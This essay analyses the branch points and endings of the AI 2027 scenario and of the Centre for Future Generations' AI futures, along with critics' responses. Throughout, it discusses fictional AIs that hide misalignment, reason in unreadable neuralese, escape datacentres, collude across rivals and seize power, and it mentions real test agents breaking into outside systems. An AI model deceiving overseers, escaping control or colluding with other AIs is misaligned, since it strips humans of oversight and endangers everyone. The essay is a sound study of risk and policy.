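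| Safer-4 is aligned, April 2028 | A chain of better-understood predecessors | Safety arguments that hold although AIs wrote most of them |
| America and China make a deal, July 2028 | An American AI that is loyal | A misaligned rival that prefers bargaining to fighting |

The biggest piece of luck in the slowdown ending is that people solve alignment in three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this ending is not a recommendation and admit that its technical assumptions are optimistic, though they make similar assumptions in the other ending. When the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 works out by November how to make Agent-5 share its aims, which is its own version of the alignment problem. Humans can also partly understand Agent-4's research in both endings. Because alignment is solvable in both, the pair allows a fair comparison of the two votes. But the slowdown as described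 would fail if people needed two years to solve alignment.

The merger also depends on the rival companies' leaders cooperating with the presidential order, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes. The leaders bring no lawsuits and accept token payments for their computing power in return for positions in the new structure. The merger raises OpenBrain's computing power from twice DeepCent's to five times as much, which is how OpenBrain gets back ahead in the story after the slowdown uses up its original two-month lead. If the rivals fought the order in court, the same vote could leave DeepCent ahead.

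In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain slows down only from October to February, when the President chooses to race again. The vote to slow down delays superintelligence in *AI 2027* by four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. The slowdown that the same group later recommended would last about a decade. Safer-3 advises the President that a deal could leave more time to make its successors safe, but he turns that option down, and things go well anyway. A reader could as easily conclude from this ending that racing is fine once the AI is aligned as that slowing down is wise.

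The committee's vote affects the 2028 deal only by determining whether the American AI is loyal. Both endings include a treaty between the United States and China, a jointly designed system called Consensus-1, job losses that people hardly mind, and new medicines every week. Someone living through 2028 or 2029 would have trouble telling which ending they were in, and in the race ending most people believe researchers have solved alignment. Peace and prosperity would therefore be poor evidence that the committee had voted correctly.

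A scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after a vote to slow down, researchers have a 0.8 chance of solving alignment within months. Suppose also that a workable merger, no seizure of power and no war with China each have a 0.8 chance, given that the earlier steps have gone well. The chance of all four is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.41, so this route would fail more often than not. Failure at one step need not mean disaster. If the merger fell through, for instance, America might take the Chinese offer of a mutual slowdown more seriously.

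Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, summarized it at its launch without mentioning the vote. His post *Introducing AI 2027* divides the future by whether the AI is aligned. If it isn't, it could move against humans as early as 2030. If it is, power falls by default to a few dozen technology bosses and government officials, which he calls "technofeudalism". This split is closer to a chance branch, because no actor can simply choose that an AI will be aligned. It may also better explain why the endings differ, since the vote matters mostly because it changes the odds of alignment.

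### How the authors made the split

The authors finished the race ending, in which humans go extinct, before returning to October 2027 to write a more hopeful one.

In a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, one of the authors says the future branches and they could write only one path through it. He then corrects himself and says they did "one and a half", because they split the story into two endings. That is a fair description of the work, since the endings share everything up to the vote. It also fits the authors' method, since they chose only the second ending for where it leads.

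This order of work may help explain why the fork comes so late. A writer revising a finished disaster story can keep the most text by changing the last decision that could have prevented the disaster. A month after the vote, Agent-5 is already managing what the committee sees, so the committee could hardly have made a later decision independently.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe the other branches they explored and dropped, but a later scenario shows which assumptions the group came to question. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It also drops the assumption that OpenBrain simply shuts Agent-4 down once it learns that the system is misaligned.

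### What an earlier branch point would have shown

October is a good point for the story to branch for several reasons. The committee has enough evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned for someone to propose stopping, but not the proof that would persuade nearly everyone to vote for it. The two-month lead is worth protecting, but a slowdown could use it up. Readers can also imagine being one of the ten people voting. In its video version of the story, 80,000 Hours pauses before the vote to ask viewers what they would do if they were on the committee.

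The single decider is also the least secure of these features. If two other American companies were a month behind OpenBrain, as in the group's later scenario, OpenBrain's committee could slow down only OpenBrain. The October vote settles so much partly because AI 2027 makes OpenBrain's American rivals weak, and even so, the President has to absorb them a month later.

By October the characters have also used up many of their better options. The shared part of the story has at least three earlier points where it could have split.

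In February 2027 a government official drafts a memo setting out options for OpenBrain, from business as usual to full nationalisation. The President's advisers from the technology industry oppose nationalisation, and he settles for stricter security requirements. This decision already has a named decider and a list of alternatives, and a fork here would have shown whether early government control leads to more caution or to a faster race with China. It could not have been a vote about misalignment, because nobody yet had much evidence of it.

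In March 2027 OpenBrain lets its AIs stop reasoning in English. The new method, which the story calls neuralese, passes long strings of numbers from one step of the AI's thinking to the next. These carry far more information than words, but people can't read them. Both endings include the switch to neuralese, and OpenBrain reverses it only after the vote to slow down. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, however, Alexander presents the switch as the difference between the endings, and he hopes that researchers who face the same choice in reality will remember it as "the decision that doomed humanity".

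If the story had split in March, OpenBrain could have taken an easier precaution by forgoing neuralese, giving up some speed seven months before the crisis, while its systems were less capable. Its researchers could then have read Agent-4's reasoning instead of inferring its aims from probes, and the committee might have had clear evidence or no crisis at all. In a side note, Kokotajlo and colleagues agree that if the AIs that first automate research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story more optimistic. But a rival might have adopted neuralese and pulled ahead, so a March branch would have needed to show how OpenBrain stayed competitive without it.

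In August 2027, before Agent-4 exists, China makes overtures about an arms-control treaty, but American diplomats don't take them up, as officials prefer to increase the US lead. A branch at this point would have tested a slowdown by both countries, which might not have required the United States to give up its position. Such a slowdown would have depended on verification, since each government would expect the other to hide some computing power.

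An earlier fork would have given the endings more months to diverge, making it harder for readers to tell which difference mattered. Readers might also have taken the March decision for routine engineering, with no leak, hearing or vote to mark it as important. But a fork at the moment of crisis can leave readers thinking that the important decision comes after a warning and is made by a few people at the top.

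Alexander draws a similar conclusion from the scenario. He argues that if progress is this fast, there will be no time for a grassroots safety campaign or legislation, and the outcome will depend on company leaders, their alignment teams and other employees. The slowdown ending only partly supports him. Company insiders find the evidence and leak it, but public anger helps create the committee and then sway its vote. Alexander still sees large gains from involving more people, for example by making companies publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. He thinks this would raise the number of people examining a company's plans from tens to hundreds.

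### The pauses of 2026

Real companies began pausing some of their work more than a year before the fictional vote. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the AI developer's own monitoring catches the problem.

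OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Its rival Anthropic had found that its own models had breached outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

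OpenAI began releasing its new model GPT-6 Astra in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that, within days, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI paused again later that month after another incident. The Associated Press reported that this pause covered training of its latest models and that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

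Unlike in the October vote, each company's managers decided for themselves, without a joint committee that gave government officials votes. They stopped particular activities for limited periods while other work continued, and OpenAI released a major model between two of its pauses. A writer turning these months into a branching story would have trouble finding the branch point, and several possible paths would look much the same a few weeks later.

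The evidence also differed, because OpenBrain's committee had to interpret ambiguous signs from inside a system that had done no visible damage. In 2026, outsiders had already suffered break-ins, so nobody needed a probe to know that something had gone wrong. But a break-in during a test does not establish that a system has lasting goals of its own, which is what the committee needed to know about Agent-4. A company can respond to a break-in by improving its security and restarting, as OpenAI did in August. If the system is working against the company, better security may only hide the problem, as the quick fixes do in the race ending.

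The slowdown in *AI 2027* resembles these pauses more than the single vote suggests, because it is also temporary. OpenBrain stops using one system, continues its research with weaker ones and is racing again by February. The larger difference is that the President in the story removes OpenBrain's American rivals within weeks. In July 2026, experts told Fortune that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would bind them all at once and let someone verify that they were slowing down.

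OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work without such an arrangement, which counts against the strongest version of that claim. But a two-week pause in one kind of training is a much smaller sacrifice than the slowdown OpenBrain's committee was considering, which used up a two-month lead over China. The 2026 pauses show that companies will stop some work for a while after a visible failure, but they are a poor guide to how the same companies would choose if the evidence were ambiguous and stopping meant losing first place.

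## How readers took the slowdown ending of AI 2027

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, they said three times on its website that they were not recommending what happens in it. The next day a blogger predicted that most people would ignore these disclaimers. Some readers did treat the slowdown ending as a policy proposal. Others wanted a slowdown but did not believe it would go the way the story describes, and at least one asked the team to write its own preferred ending.

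### What the authors disclaimed

Readers could miss any of the three notices, depending on which parts they read.

| Where the notice stands | What the team tells readers | How a reader could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The introduction | *AI 2027* is not "a recommendation or exhortation" | By going straight to the story |
| A box just before the choice of endings | The team does not endorse many of the choices in either branch, thinks slowing down is a better choice than racing, and will publish its recommendations later | By skipping the box |
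| After the last scene of the slowdown ending | The team does not endorse many actions in either ending, and this one makes optimistic technical assumptions | By reading only the race ending, or stopping early |

The box is the most informative, but its title, "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", is misleading by itself. The team mentions only in a parenthesis inside the box that it prefers the vote to slow down, so someone who reads only the title could conclude that the team has no view on the vote. Elsewhere on the site, Kokotajlo and colleagues call some of their boxes "expandables", so readers may have to open this one to find the parenthesis.

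The team therefore endorses the choice at the branch point but not the ending that follows. This is coherent, since one can support a decision and still disagree with much of what comes after it. But the vote is the only choice the team calls good, so readers have to guess what it thinks of the others, such as the forced merger of OpenBrain's American rivals or the President's decision in February 2028 to race again. In the box, the team links to an op-ed for its own policy views and promises later work "quite different from what is depicted here".

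The notices are less prominent in the PDF edition. Kokotajlo and colleagues still call the slowdown ending the more hopeful one in its preface, but they omit the sentence about not recommending anything. They also move the box to Appendix M, so a reader who reaches the endings finds only the box's title and a pointer to the appendix before the race ending.

Many people probably came across the story without seeing the website. 80,000 Hours said on its podcast that the site had something like a million visitors in the first few weeks, and that video adaptations had millions of views. People who watch a video see the notices only if the video includes them.

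In the closing notice, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the slowdown ending their best guess at how people could "muddle through" with a good deal of luck. They think many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, are aiming for something like it, and they ask the companies to write a scenario of their own, perhaps ten pages long, showing what success would look like. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that most of these people are arguably aiming for something closer to the race ending, because they believe their AIs won't be misaligned in the first place. From private conversations, they gather that most people at the leading companies don't expect to need a slowdown.

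The slowdown ending is partly a sketch of other people's plan, by writers who doubt it would work and wanted criticism from readers more optimistic than they are. The story itself doesn't mention this, so a reader who misses the notice will probably assume the happier ending is what the team hopes to bring about.

### Readers who saw a policy

Sergey, a blogger writing in *LessDoom*, broadly accepted the AI 2027 team's timeline but objected to the pair of endings. People get abundance and democracy if they do roughly what the team thinks is right, and everyone dies if they do what it thinks is wrong. Sergey expected most people to read this as "a serious policy endorsement" whatever disclaimers the team added.

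He was guessing how other people would react and had no survey to support him. But his guess is partly right about the team as well as its readers, because the team does endorse the vote to slow down. Readers would be wrong only if they assumed that the team also endorses what OpenBrain and the President do afterwards.

Sergey's other complaint, which is harder to answer with a disclaimer, is that neither ending shows a Chinese victory, though he thinks an American slowdown would make one much more likely. He argues that anyone serious about slowing down unilaterally should write that story too. He goes too far in claiming that the endings ignore this risk completely, because DeepCent does catch up after the vote to slow down. But OpenBrain then regains its lead using its rivals' computing power, so readers never find out what happens if DeepCent stays ahead.

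A commenter on his post disputed the premise, arguing that racing encourages the other side to race, that the two countries could sign a treaty, and that Chinese leaders seem more worried about AI and less interested in racing than Sergey assumes. The commenter also doubted that a Chinese victory would matter much, since a misaligned AI would kill everyone wherever it came from. On this view, the winner's nationality matters only if the AI obeys its makers and China would do more harm with it than the United States would.

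This last argument works only if Agent-4 is misaligned, because racing then leads to disaster anyway and slowing down can hardly make things worse. If Agent-4 is harmless, racing might have gone fairly well, and a slowdown that let a misaligned Chinese system win would be a terrible mistake. The committee does not know whether Agent-4 is misaligned, but it is in both published endings. Sergey's missing ending would therefore be most useful if the warning signs turned out to be a false alarm. It would show the most harm that slowing down could do, and readers could then ask how likely such a false alarm is.

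The same worry about China came up when an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, whom Rodriguez and Cox count among the readers of *AI 2027*, replied that he did not know, partly because China might not pause. One forum user responded that in both endings of the scenario China does not pause and gets a misaligned AI, so the outcome depends on whether the Americans slow down long enough to align their own.

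That is a fair summary of the plot, though it leaves out the pause treaty that China offers in the race ending. But the plot is weak evidence about a real pause. DeepCent's system is misaligned in both endings because the team wrote it that way, and the American slowdown succeeds because the team was looking for a way to reach a better outcome. If Vance doubts that a pause would work, he needs reasons to think that China would fail to align its AI, and the story can provide them only if its technical assumptions are sound.

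SE Gyges reads the scenario more suspiciously in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, treating it as mainly a variation on an OpenAI business plan. Gyges thinks that readers like Vance, who do not follow AI closely, will naturally take OpenBrain for OpenAI. A government could hardly do more for a company than liquidate its competitors and let it absorb their staff and hardware. The commenter S.K. points to the merger in the slowdown ending, where the President does much the same for OpenBrain.

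The team probably did not set out to help OpenAI. It invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 on bad terms. According to 80,000 Hours, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though this meant giving up millions of dollars in equity. But the disclaimers do little to answer Gyges, because the team writes that it rejects many of the choices in the story without specifying whether the merger is one of them. A sentence about the merger would have been more useful than another general warning.

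Short summaries can also misstate the policy in the slowdown ending. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes an "alternate ending" in which governments intervene. Calling it "alternate" implies that the race ending is the main story, which fits the order in which the team wrote them. But American officials sit on the Oversight Committee in both endings. Someone who read only this summary might think the scenario is about whether governments should regulate AI, although its government has already intervened and might still choose badly.

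### Readers who found the ending too lucky

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, had nearly the opposite worry to Sergey's. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, speaking only for himself, he complains that people covering the scenario were giving too little attention to its main point. He reads the team as predicting a strong chance that all humans will be effectively dead within six years, and he agrees with that prediction.

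Harms thinks the race ending is the only realistic one. He calls the slowdown ending "an exercise in hope" and finds it full of "wildly optimistic miracles". He does not object to such exercises if writers label them clearly. He accepts that the team did not mean the ending to be realistic, but suspects he believes in it even less than they do.

Harms also objects that an AI as capable as Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* by 2027, so it would know that a committee might vote to shut it down. He expects it to prepare by escaping from its datacentres. If it escaped before October, the committee could vote to slow down and still fail to stop it, so the vote would no longer decide which ending happens.

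Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered whether Agent-4 would try to escape. In a note to the PDF, they call this possible but not the most likely course, since people would probably notice eventually and Agent-4 would lose more than it gained. If it stays and appears loyal, OpenBrain will let it design its successor. They also list reasons they could be wrong, for instance that Agent-4 might find it hard to make the successor share its goals. Neither side can settle this by pointing to the story, because staying helps Agent-4 in the race ending and ruins it in the slowdown ending. Its best strategy depends on how likely it thinks a shutdown is, compared with the risk of getting caught while escaping.

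Harms also objects on technical grounds to the trial and error that produces Safer-2. He likes the idea of AIs that reason in readable English. But if researchers keep choosing whichever model looks safe, they may end up with one that looks safe but isn't. He calls this method an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training an AI against the signs that people use to detect trouble. The story's researchers would need a check that they had not used to choose the model.

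Harms raises broader political objections in the MIRI essay. He thinks leaders who are used to managing people will respond to misalignment by demanding better oversight instead of a fundamentally different kind of AI. He argues that if one country went back to weaker models, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, enthusiasts would take the models to a third country and continue there. He thinks that only a global moratorium would be likely to work and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. He also doubts that Americans would hold a calm election in 2028 with so much at stake.

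Yet Harms calls slowing down an urgent goal. He thinks that if the world somehow reaches 2050 without handing control to AI or causing some other huge disaster, it will probably be safe. He expects that slowing down would probably fail, but that racing is even more likely to fail. On the committee, he would presumably vote with the four members who lose in the race ending. His case shows that a reader can find a good ending implausible and still support the choice that leads to it.

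Some people worry that a frightening forecast can help bring about what it describes, by convincing companies and governments that everyone else will race. Harms agrees that nobody should assume a race is unavoidable, but thinks forecasters should still write down what they believe. He hopes that people may stop racing if enough of them understand why it is a bad strategy and know that others understand it too.

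Harms also asks the team how its tabletop exercises ended, which would help readers more than a third ending. If the players slowed down in three games and raced in 22, to use invented numbers, readers would at least know that the slowdown was the rarer choice. The figures would be poor estimates of what a government would do, since the players are not real officials, but readers now have two endings of similar prominence and no figures.

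### The ending that readers asked for

One forum user who admired both endings asked for a second good ending, based on actions the team does recommend. It would make the same technical assumptions as the bad ending, but the policymakers and executives the team hopes to influence would steer events towards a good outcome. The team would then not need to warn people against copying what those characters do.

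A member of the team replied that they had tried. In the version they had in mind, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop when they find evidence of severe misalignment. The two governments sign a treaty to pause work on smarter-than-human AI and enforce the pause by controlling computing power. Humans drive this treaty, unlike the one in the published ending, which AIs negotiate. Researchers then take as long as they need to solve alignment, anywhere from one year to 20 or more.

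The plan would also give a wide range of parties a formal say in the project, and no single party would have sole access to an AI without safety restrictions. Eventually a large share of humanity would help decide what the AI should value. One possibility was to give each person a share of the resources in space and let people trade, with rules against blackmail.

The team gave up on this ending because it was hard to make it feel realistic. That difficulty counts against the plan by the standard of scenario scrutiny.

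The forum user was less troubled, arguing that regulation makes a dull story and that large policy changes sound unrealistic even when they are about to happen. People would have laughed at someone who predicted that European powers would accept their colonies' independence, or that a Soviet leader would let the republics leave. This is a fair warning about the method, since a story can seem implausible just because it is unfamiliar. But both examples are predictions that would have come true. People have also laughed at plenty of wrong forecasts, so the team's difficulty is still some evidence against the plan.

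How strong this evidence is depends on which part of the story failed, which the team member did not explain. It would be a serious problem for the plan if nobody could think of a reason for both governments to stop at the same moment, but it would not matter if the meetings were just boring to read about.

The user also suggested an easier option, adding this summary of the preferred plan to the disclaimer. It would have taken a paragraph, and readers could have compared it directly with the slowdown they had just read. Another reader wanted a full scenario, arguing that people who see only dire futures become fatalistic and need an account of how things could go well. The team member expected to work on the policies next, probably in ordinary papers and blog posts, but the group eventually published its recommendation as a scenario, *AI 2040*.

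### From "more hopeful" to "concentration of power"

In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the slowdown ending more hopeful. A year later, Rodriguez and Cox summarized it as "an irreversible concentration of power", one of two disasters alongside human extinction. They were presenting new work by Kokotajlo's team, but the wording was their own, so it is not a retraction by the team.

They could describe it this way without changing the plot because the notes from 2025 already contain the darker view. In one, Kokotajlo and Lifland borrow the term "Conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, where it refers to people with the power to shape all later generations as they please. They identify the Conditioners as the misaligned AIs in the race ending and as the members of the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

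In another note, however, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the long-run outcome of the slowdown ending to be very positive for most people, compared with what those people expected in 2025. Both "more hopeful" and "concentration of power" can be accurate descriptions of this ending, because most people might be rich, healthy and safe while a handful of others hold all the power and could take those benefits away.

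"Irreversible" goes beyond the story, which leaves open whether the committee gives up its power. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the members would probably hold power indefinitely only if they did not give it up. The closing notice partly credits success to "virtuous people winning power struggles", which suggests that the team hoped they would give it up. The team also thinks the members would most likely have fought this out in 2028. By 2030 they would probably know who had won, even if the public did not, so the cheerful last scenes could be taking place under a hidden dictatorship.

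The two labels also come from different comparisons. In 2025 the alternative was extinction, which makes almost any other ending look hopeful. In 2026 Rodriguez and Cox compared *AI 2027* with a plan that would spread power widely and keep the whole process reversible. They introduced the plan as what should happen "instead", so they also had a reason to emphasise the earlier endings' flaws.

People who remember the slowdown ending as the good ending may cite it as the team's ideal, although the team never said so and those introducing its later work describe it as a failure. A plainer name, such as "the ending in which humans keep control", would have fit both views of the ending because it leaves open which humans.

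### Rival branches

Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios. They suggested that writers branch off wherever they thought the story began to go wrong, which did not have to be the October vote. For example, a critic who thinks the team is wrong about the size of OpenBrain's lead would change that premise and so write an assumption branch.

In the MIRI essay, Harms goes through AI 2027 month by month and, where he disagrees, describes what he expects to happen instead. His predictions form a consistent alternative scenario, though he does not turn them into a finished story.

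| | *AI 2027* | Harms's version |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | OpenBrain is 3–9 months ahead of the others | Several companies are roughly level |
| China in August 2027 | About two months behind | Possibly level or ahead |
| Systems like Agent-4 | September 2027 | Around the end of 2027 or the start of 2028 |
| What Agent-4 does | Stays in its datacentre and designs a successor | Escapes and prepares for an attempt to shut it down |

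Harms expects the American companies to stay close in capability because employees change jobs and talk at parties, and because companies publish results and spy on one another. China, with fewer chips but possibly better algorithms, could catch up by combining its projects while the American companies are still competing with one another. A blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and the growing effort of coordinating enormous numbers of AI workers both help delay Agent-4.

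These changes would make the October vote far less important, since systems like Agent-4 would exist elsewhere in the United States and in China. Harms can imagine the White House bringing the companies together, but in response to reports that China is ahead, which would be a poor reason to slow down. Leaders would see plenty of warning signs, all ambiguous enough to ignore. Humans lose control in Harms's version because they cannot coordinate, whereas in the race ending of *AI 2027* they lose it because Agent-5 outwits them. A hopeful branch from his version would have to begin with an agreement between governments, probably well before October.

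A member of the team responded to the point about competition by saying that their tabletop exercises did include several separate companies. Over the previous six months, he had also come to think the race was closer than he had realised. But he still considered a single leader a reasonable guess, since within a few years one company might well regain a lead of a couple of months.

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) describes a closer race. The AI Futures Project published it, so it is the group's own variation on AI 2027 rather than a rival's answer. It is not a third ending, because it changes the premises instead of keeping them and continuing from the same vote.

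Sergey had asked for a similar change in his response the day after *AI 2027* appeared. He objected that the takeover depends on identical AIs that share a memory humans can't read, all work on the next version, and face no equally advanced AI elsewhere. He wrote that four companies actually had models at roughly the same level. With several different AIs, a misaligned one would have to hide its plans from the others or persuade them to help. Sergey thought they would help only if they were misaligned in the same way.

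*AI 2027* already contains a reply to that last step. In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs make their deal against humanity even though they want different things, so competing AIs do not need the same goals to cooperate against people. Sergey's safeguard works only if at least one AI reports the others' offers to humans, as Safer-4 does in the slowdown ending, and the humans are willing and able to act on the report.

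## Scenario sets from the Centre for Future Generations and the UK government

Veld's scenario changes a premise of *AI 2027* and tells one story from there. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) starts from five different groups of premises and gives each story two endings. The stories are in a separate document, which matches the web version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, except in one scenario.

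### Five scenarios from two variables

The two variables are whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and yields useful but narrow products. In Big AI, a few American companies sell capable agents and control the market. Progress is faster in the other three. Governments cooperate after a frightening incident in Diplomacy, the United States and China treat AI as a military asset in Arms Race, and AI systems take over their own development in Take-off.

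Two variables with two values each give only four combinations, so they can't account for the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios. Özcan and colleagues say that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position on them is approximate. Diplomacy and Arms Race differ mainly in how governments behave. In both, the computing power used for the largest training runs initially grows by a factor of 3.25 a year, compared with 2.5 in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off.

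Each scenario also has four baseline assumptions. One assumption in Diplomacy is that a crisis leads to international cooperation, which governments would have to choose. The set therefore treats some important decisions as premises.

The team excluded futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not misused on a large scale. It did not think such futures unlikely, but it considered misuse more relevant to policy. The number of endings in which open models do harm therefore partly reflects this choice.

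The team also ruled out an arms race without AI that can automate AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a security priority without the gains from that automation. This is doubtful, because governments can start a race based on a belief that turns out to be wrong. In the Arms Race scenario itself, the state projects begin because of a shared belief in AI's strategic value.

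The set is not independent of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the outside experts who commented on the scenarios, and the team used the *AI 2027* forecast of computing power as a benchmark. Agreement between the two projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had never spoken.

### Arms Race: an invasion or a blockade

In mid-2026 the American President brings the three leading AI companies into a secret government project. China merges its companies' efforts and, in 2027, steals several recent American models, which lets it catch up by June. It then falls behind again, and in February 2028 an American cyberattack sets it back another month. That July the Chinese President proposes that both countries pause military AI, linking the offer to Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. The United States refuses, arguing that a pause nobody can verify would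 be meaningless.

The story splits a month later, in August 2028, when China invades Taiwan in Hot War and blockades it in Multipolar World. This is a decision branch because China's leadership chooses between the two, but the narrator gives no reason for either choice.

In Hot War, largely automated command systems retaliate within seconds. As the war turns against China, its President orders strikes on American data centres. The United States hits data centres in China and warns that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike. The story ends before anyone knows whether the warning works.

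In Multipolar World, the United States gives China 72 hours to lift the blockade, and the Chinese President threatens nuclear action. The American President then offers concessions. Both countries pause selected military AI programmes, and third-party auditors monitor data centres and chip factories. By late 2029 the world has three rival blocs, because the European Union has used its monitoring role to argue for advanced AI of its own.

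This truce depends on both the blockade and the American President's decision not to enforce his ultimatum. If he had enforced it, the same blockade could have led to the war in the other ending. At least two leaders' decisions therefore separate the endings, and a reader who credits the truce to the blockade alone would overestimate how safe a blockade is.

July might have been a more useful branch point for American policymakers. In Multipolar World, the United States accepts a partial pause soon after rejecting one, although it still cannot verify Chinese compliance with confidence. The two countries still avoid war through 2029. An ending in which the United States negotiated in July could have shown whether the two countries could reach a pause without a nuclear standoff. It would also have had to show what China wanted over Taiwan in return.

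The Centre for Future Generations says its team first assumed that state-backed competition would end in acute conflict. Outside feedback suggested that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff. The team kept both views, which produced this pair. The branch reflects a disagreement about how states behave, which may be why the August choice gets so little explanation.

### Take-off: a split that nobody notices

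Take-off splits in early 2030. By then, AI systems run entire organisations, and the people nominally in charge mostly approve their recommendations. No decision or event marks the split.

In The Cognitive Revolution, the systems keep acting in line with human welfare. Most countries introduce a universal basic income. The world becomes healthier and richer, but people increasingly feel they are no longer in control. By 2032, humanity has agreed to slow down and consider what kind of future it wants.

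In Loss of Control, people discover in early 2032 that most advanced AIs were never aligned. Drones assassinate dozens of political and corporate leaders within 24 hours. The AIs have conflicting goals, so they build a joint successor as a compromise. The successor confines people to comfortable zones with a combined area the size of North America, and by 2196 only 220 million people are left.

This is a chance branch, like the split over alignment in Alexander's summary of *AI 2027*. But the fact that separates the endings was settled during the systems' training, well before the text divides. In late 2027, a small team at FrontierAI, the leading American company, suspects that the company's models only appear aligned. Executives dismiss the concern, and researchers who raise it receive demotions and poor reviews. Someone looking for a point to intervene would do better to start in late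 2027 than in 2030.

Measuring the systems' abilities wouldn't reveal which ending was coming. The Centre for Future Generations projected scores on RE-Bench, a test from the evaluation group METR that compares AI systems with human experts on seven machine learning research tasks. From 2029, the projected scores are identical in the two endings. In Loss of Control, training compute grows faster than the trend, but only in 2031 and 2032, as the AIs consolidate power.

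The happier ending, in The Cognitive Revolution, is also less secure than it seems. The misaligned AIs in Loss of Control behave well until they control enough infrastructure that they no longer need to, and The Cognitive Revolution ends in late 2032, only months after their takeover. The AIs in The Cognitive Revolution already divert some resources to mathematical problems that interest them. A sceptical reader could conclude that they will take over too, only later.

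### The ten endings

The table follows the web version.

| Scenario | Where it splits | Ending A | Ending B | Type of pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Mid-2027, the result of a huge training run (chance) | A Bright Winter: cheap, useful AI and time to adapt | Decentralised Mayhem: uncensored open models and a wave of cyberattacks | Good against bad |
| Big AI | Early 2027, the reach of American limits on open models (decision) | The Agent Economy: growth and competition, with many office workers struggling | Silicon Blackmail: an American boom while Europe loses AI services | Closest to a trade-off, though worse for Europe in B |
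| Diplomacy | Early 2029, whether safety research succeeds (mainly chance) | Licensed Utopia: safe AI under a treaty, with power concentrated in a few firms | Unstable Pause: stalled safety research and renewed rivalry | Mostly good against bad |
| Arms Race | August 2028, invasion or blockade (decision) | Hot War: automated war and the threat of nuclear escalation | Multipolar World: a tense truce among three blocs | Very bad against bad |
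| Take-off | Early 2030, whether the AIs are aligned (chance) | The Cognitive Revolution: abundance with little human control | Loss of Control: AIs seize power | Mixed against catastrophic |

Counterintuitively, the worse of Plateau's two endings follows from the training run that succeeds. For the mayhem to occur, OmniAI, an American open-weight company, must also decide to release a comparable model, and a group of researchers must break that model's safeguards in December 2027. The ending fits poorly with Plateau's premise that extra scale brings sharply diminishing returns, because the successful run uses five times more computing power than any previous public model. However, FrontierAI also tries a new training method, which might explain the success.

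In both endings of Big AI, the American government restricts open models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (calculations used in training). In The Agent Economy, it stops their open release. Europe responds by requiring publicly funded models to be open, and a European company becomes competitive. In Silicon Blackmail, the President also bars cloud providers from hosting such training runs and claims authority over them abroad. Europe comes to depend on American firms, which begin to suspend their services when the European Commission refuses to weaken its rules.

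Özcan and colleagues give a different version of Big AI, in which the split comes in late 2027 and does not depend on an order about open models. In their Silicon Blackmail, the EU weakens its rules to keep the companies, the opposite of what it decides in the web version. Their two endings are also barely alternatives, because both could happen in the same world. The Agent Economy is about what AI agents do to jobs, and Silicon Blackmail is about how companies use their power over governments. Anyone who cites either ending by name needs to specify which version they mean.

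Before Diplomacy splits into two endings, the United States and China agree not to release their most capable new models to the public, but the agreement lets them keep developing those models. In Licensed Utopia, researchers find a reliable way to detect deception in October 2029 and a solution to AI scheming six months later. In Unstable Pause, most leading systems stop reasoning in text that people can read, and outside researchers can't study the models that the agreement keeps private. Because the same agreement precedes both endings, its value depends largely on what researchers learn while it lasts. In both endings, the two governments do not accept a safety-minded company's proposal to pause internal development as well.

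### Probability, preference and advice

The Centre for Future Generations left out likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it. Its one broad judgment of probability is that futures without major disruption are unlikely. It argues that wider use of existing systems could change work and culture even if AI stopped improving.

The team does not single out an ending as its goal. Names such as Licensed Utopia and Decentralised Mayhem suggest which futures it regards as better, but a favourable name does not mean the team endorses everything in the story. Licensed Utopia, for example, includes rising unemployment in some regions and an attempted theft of a licensed company's model.

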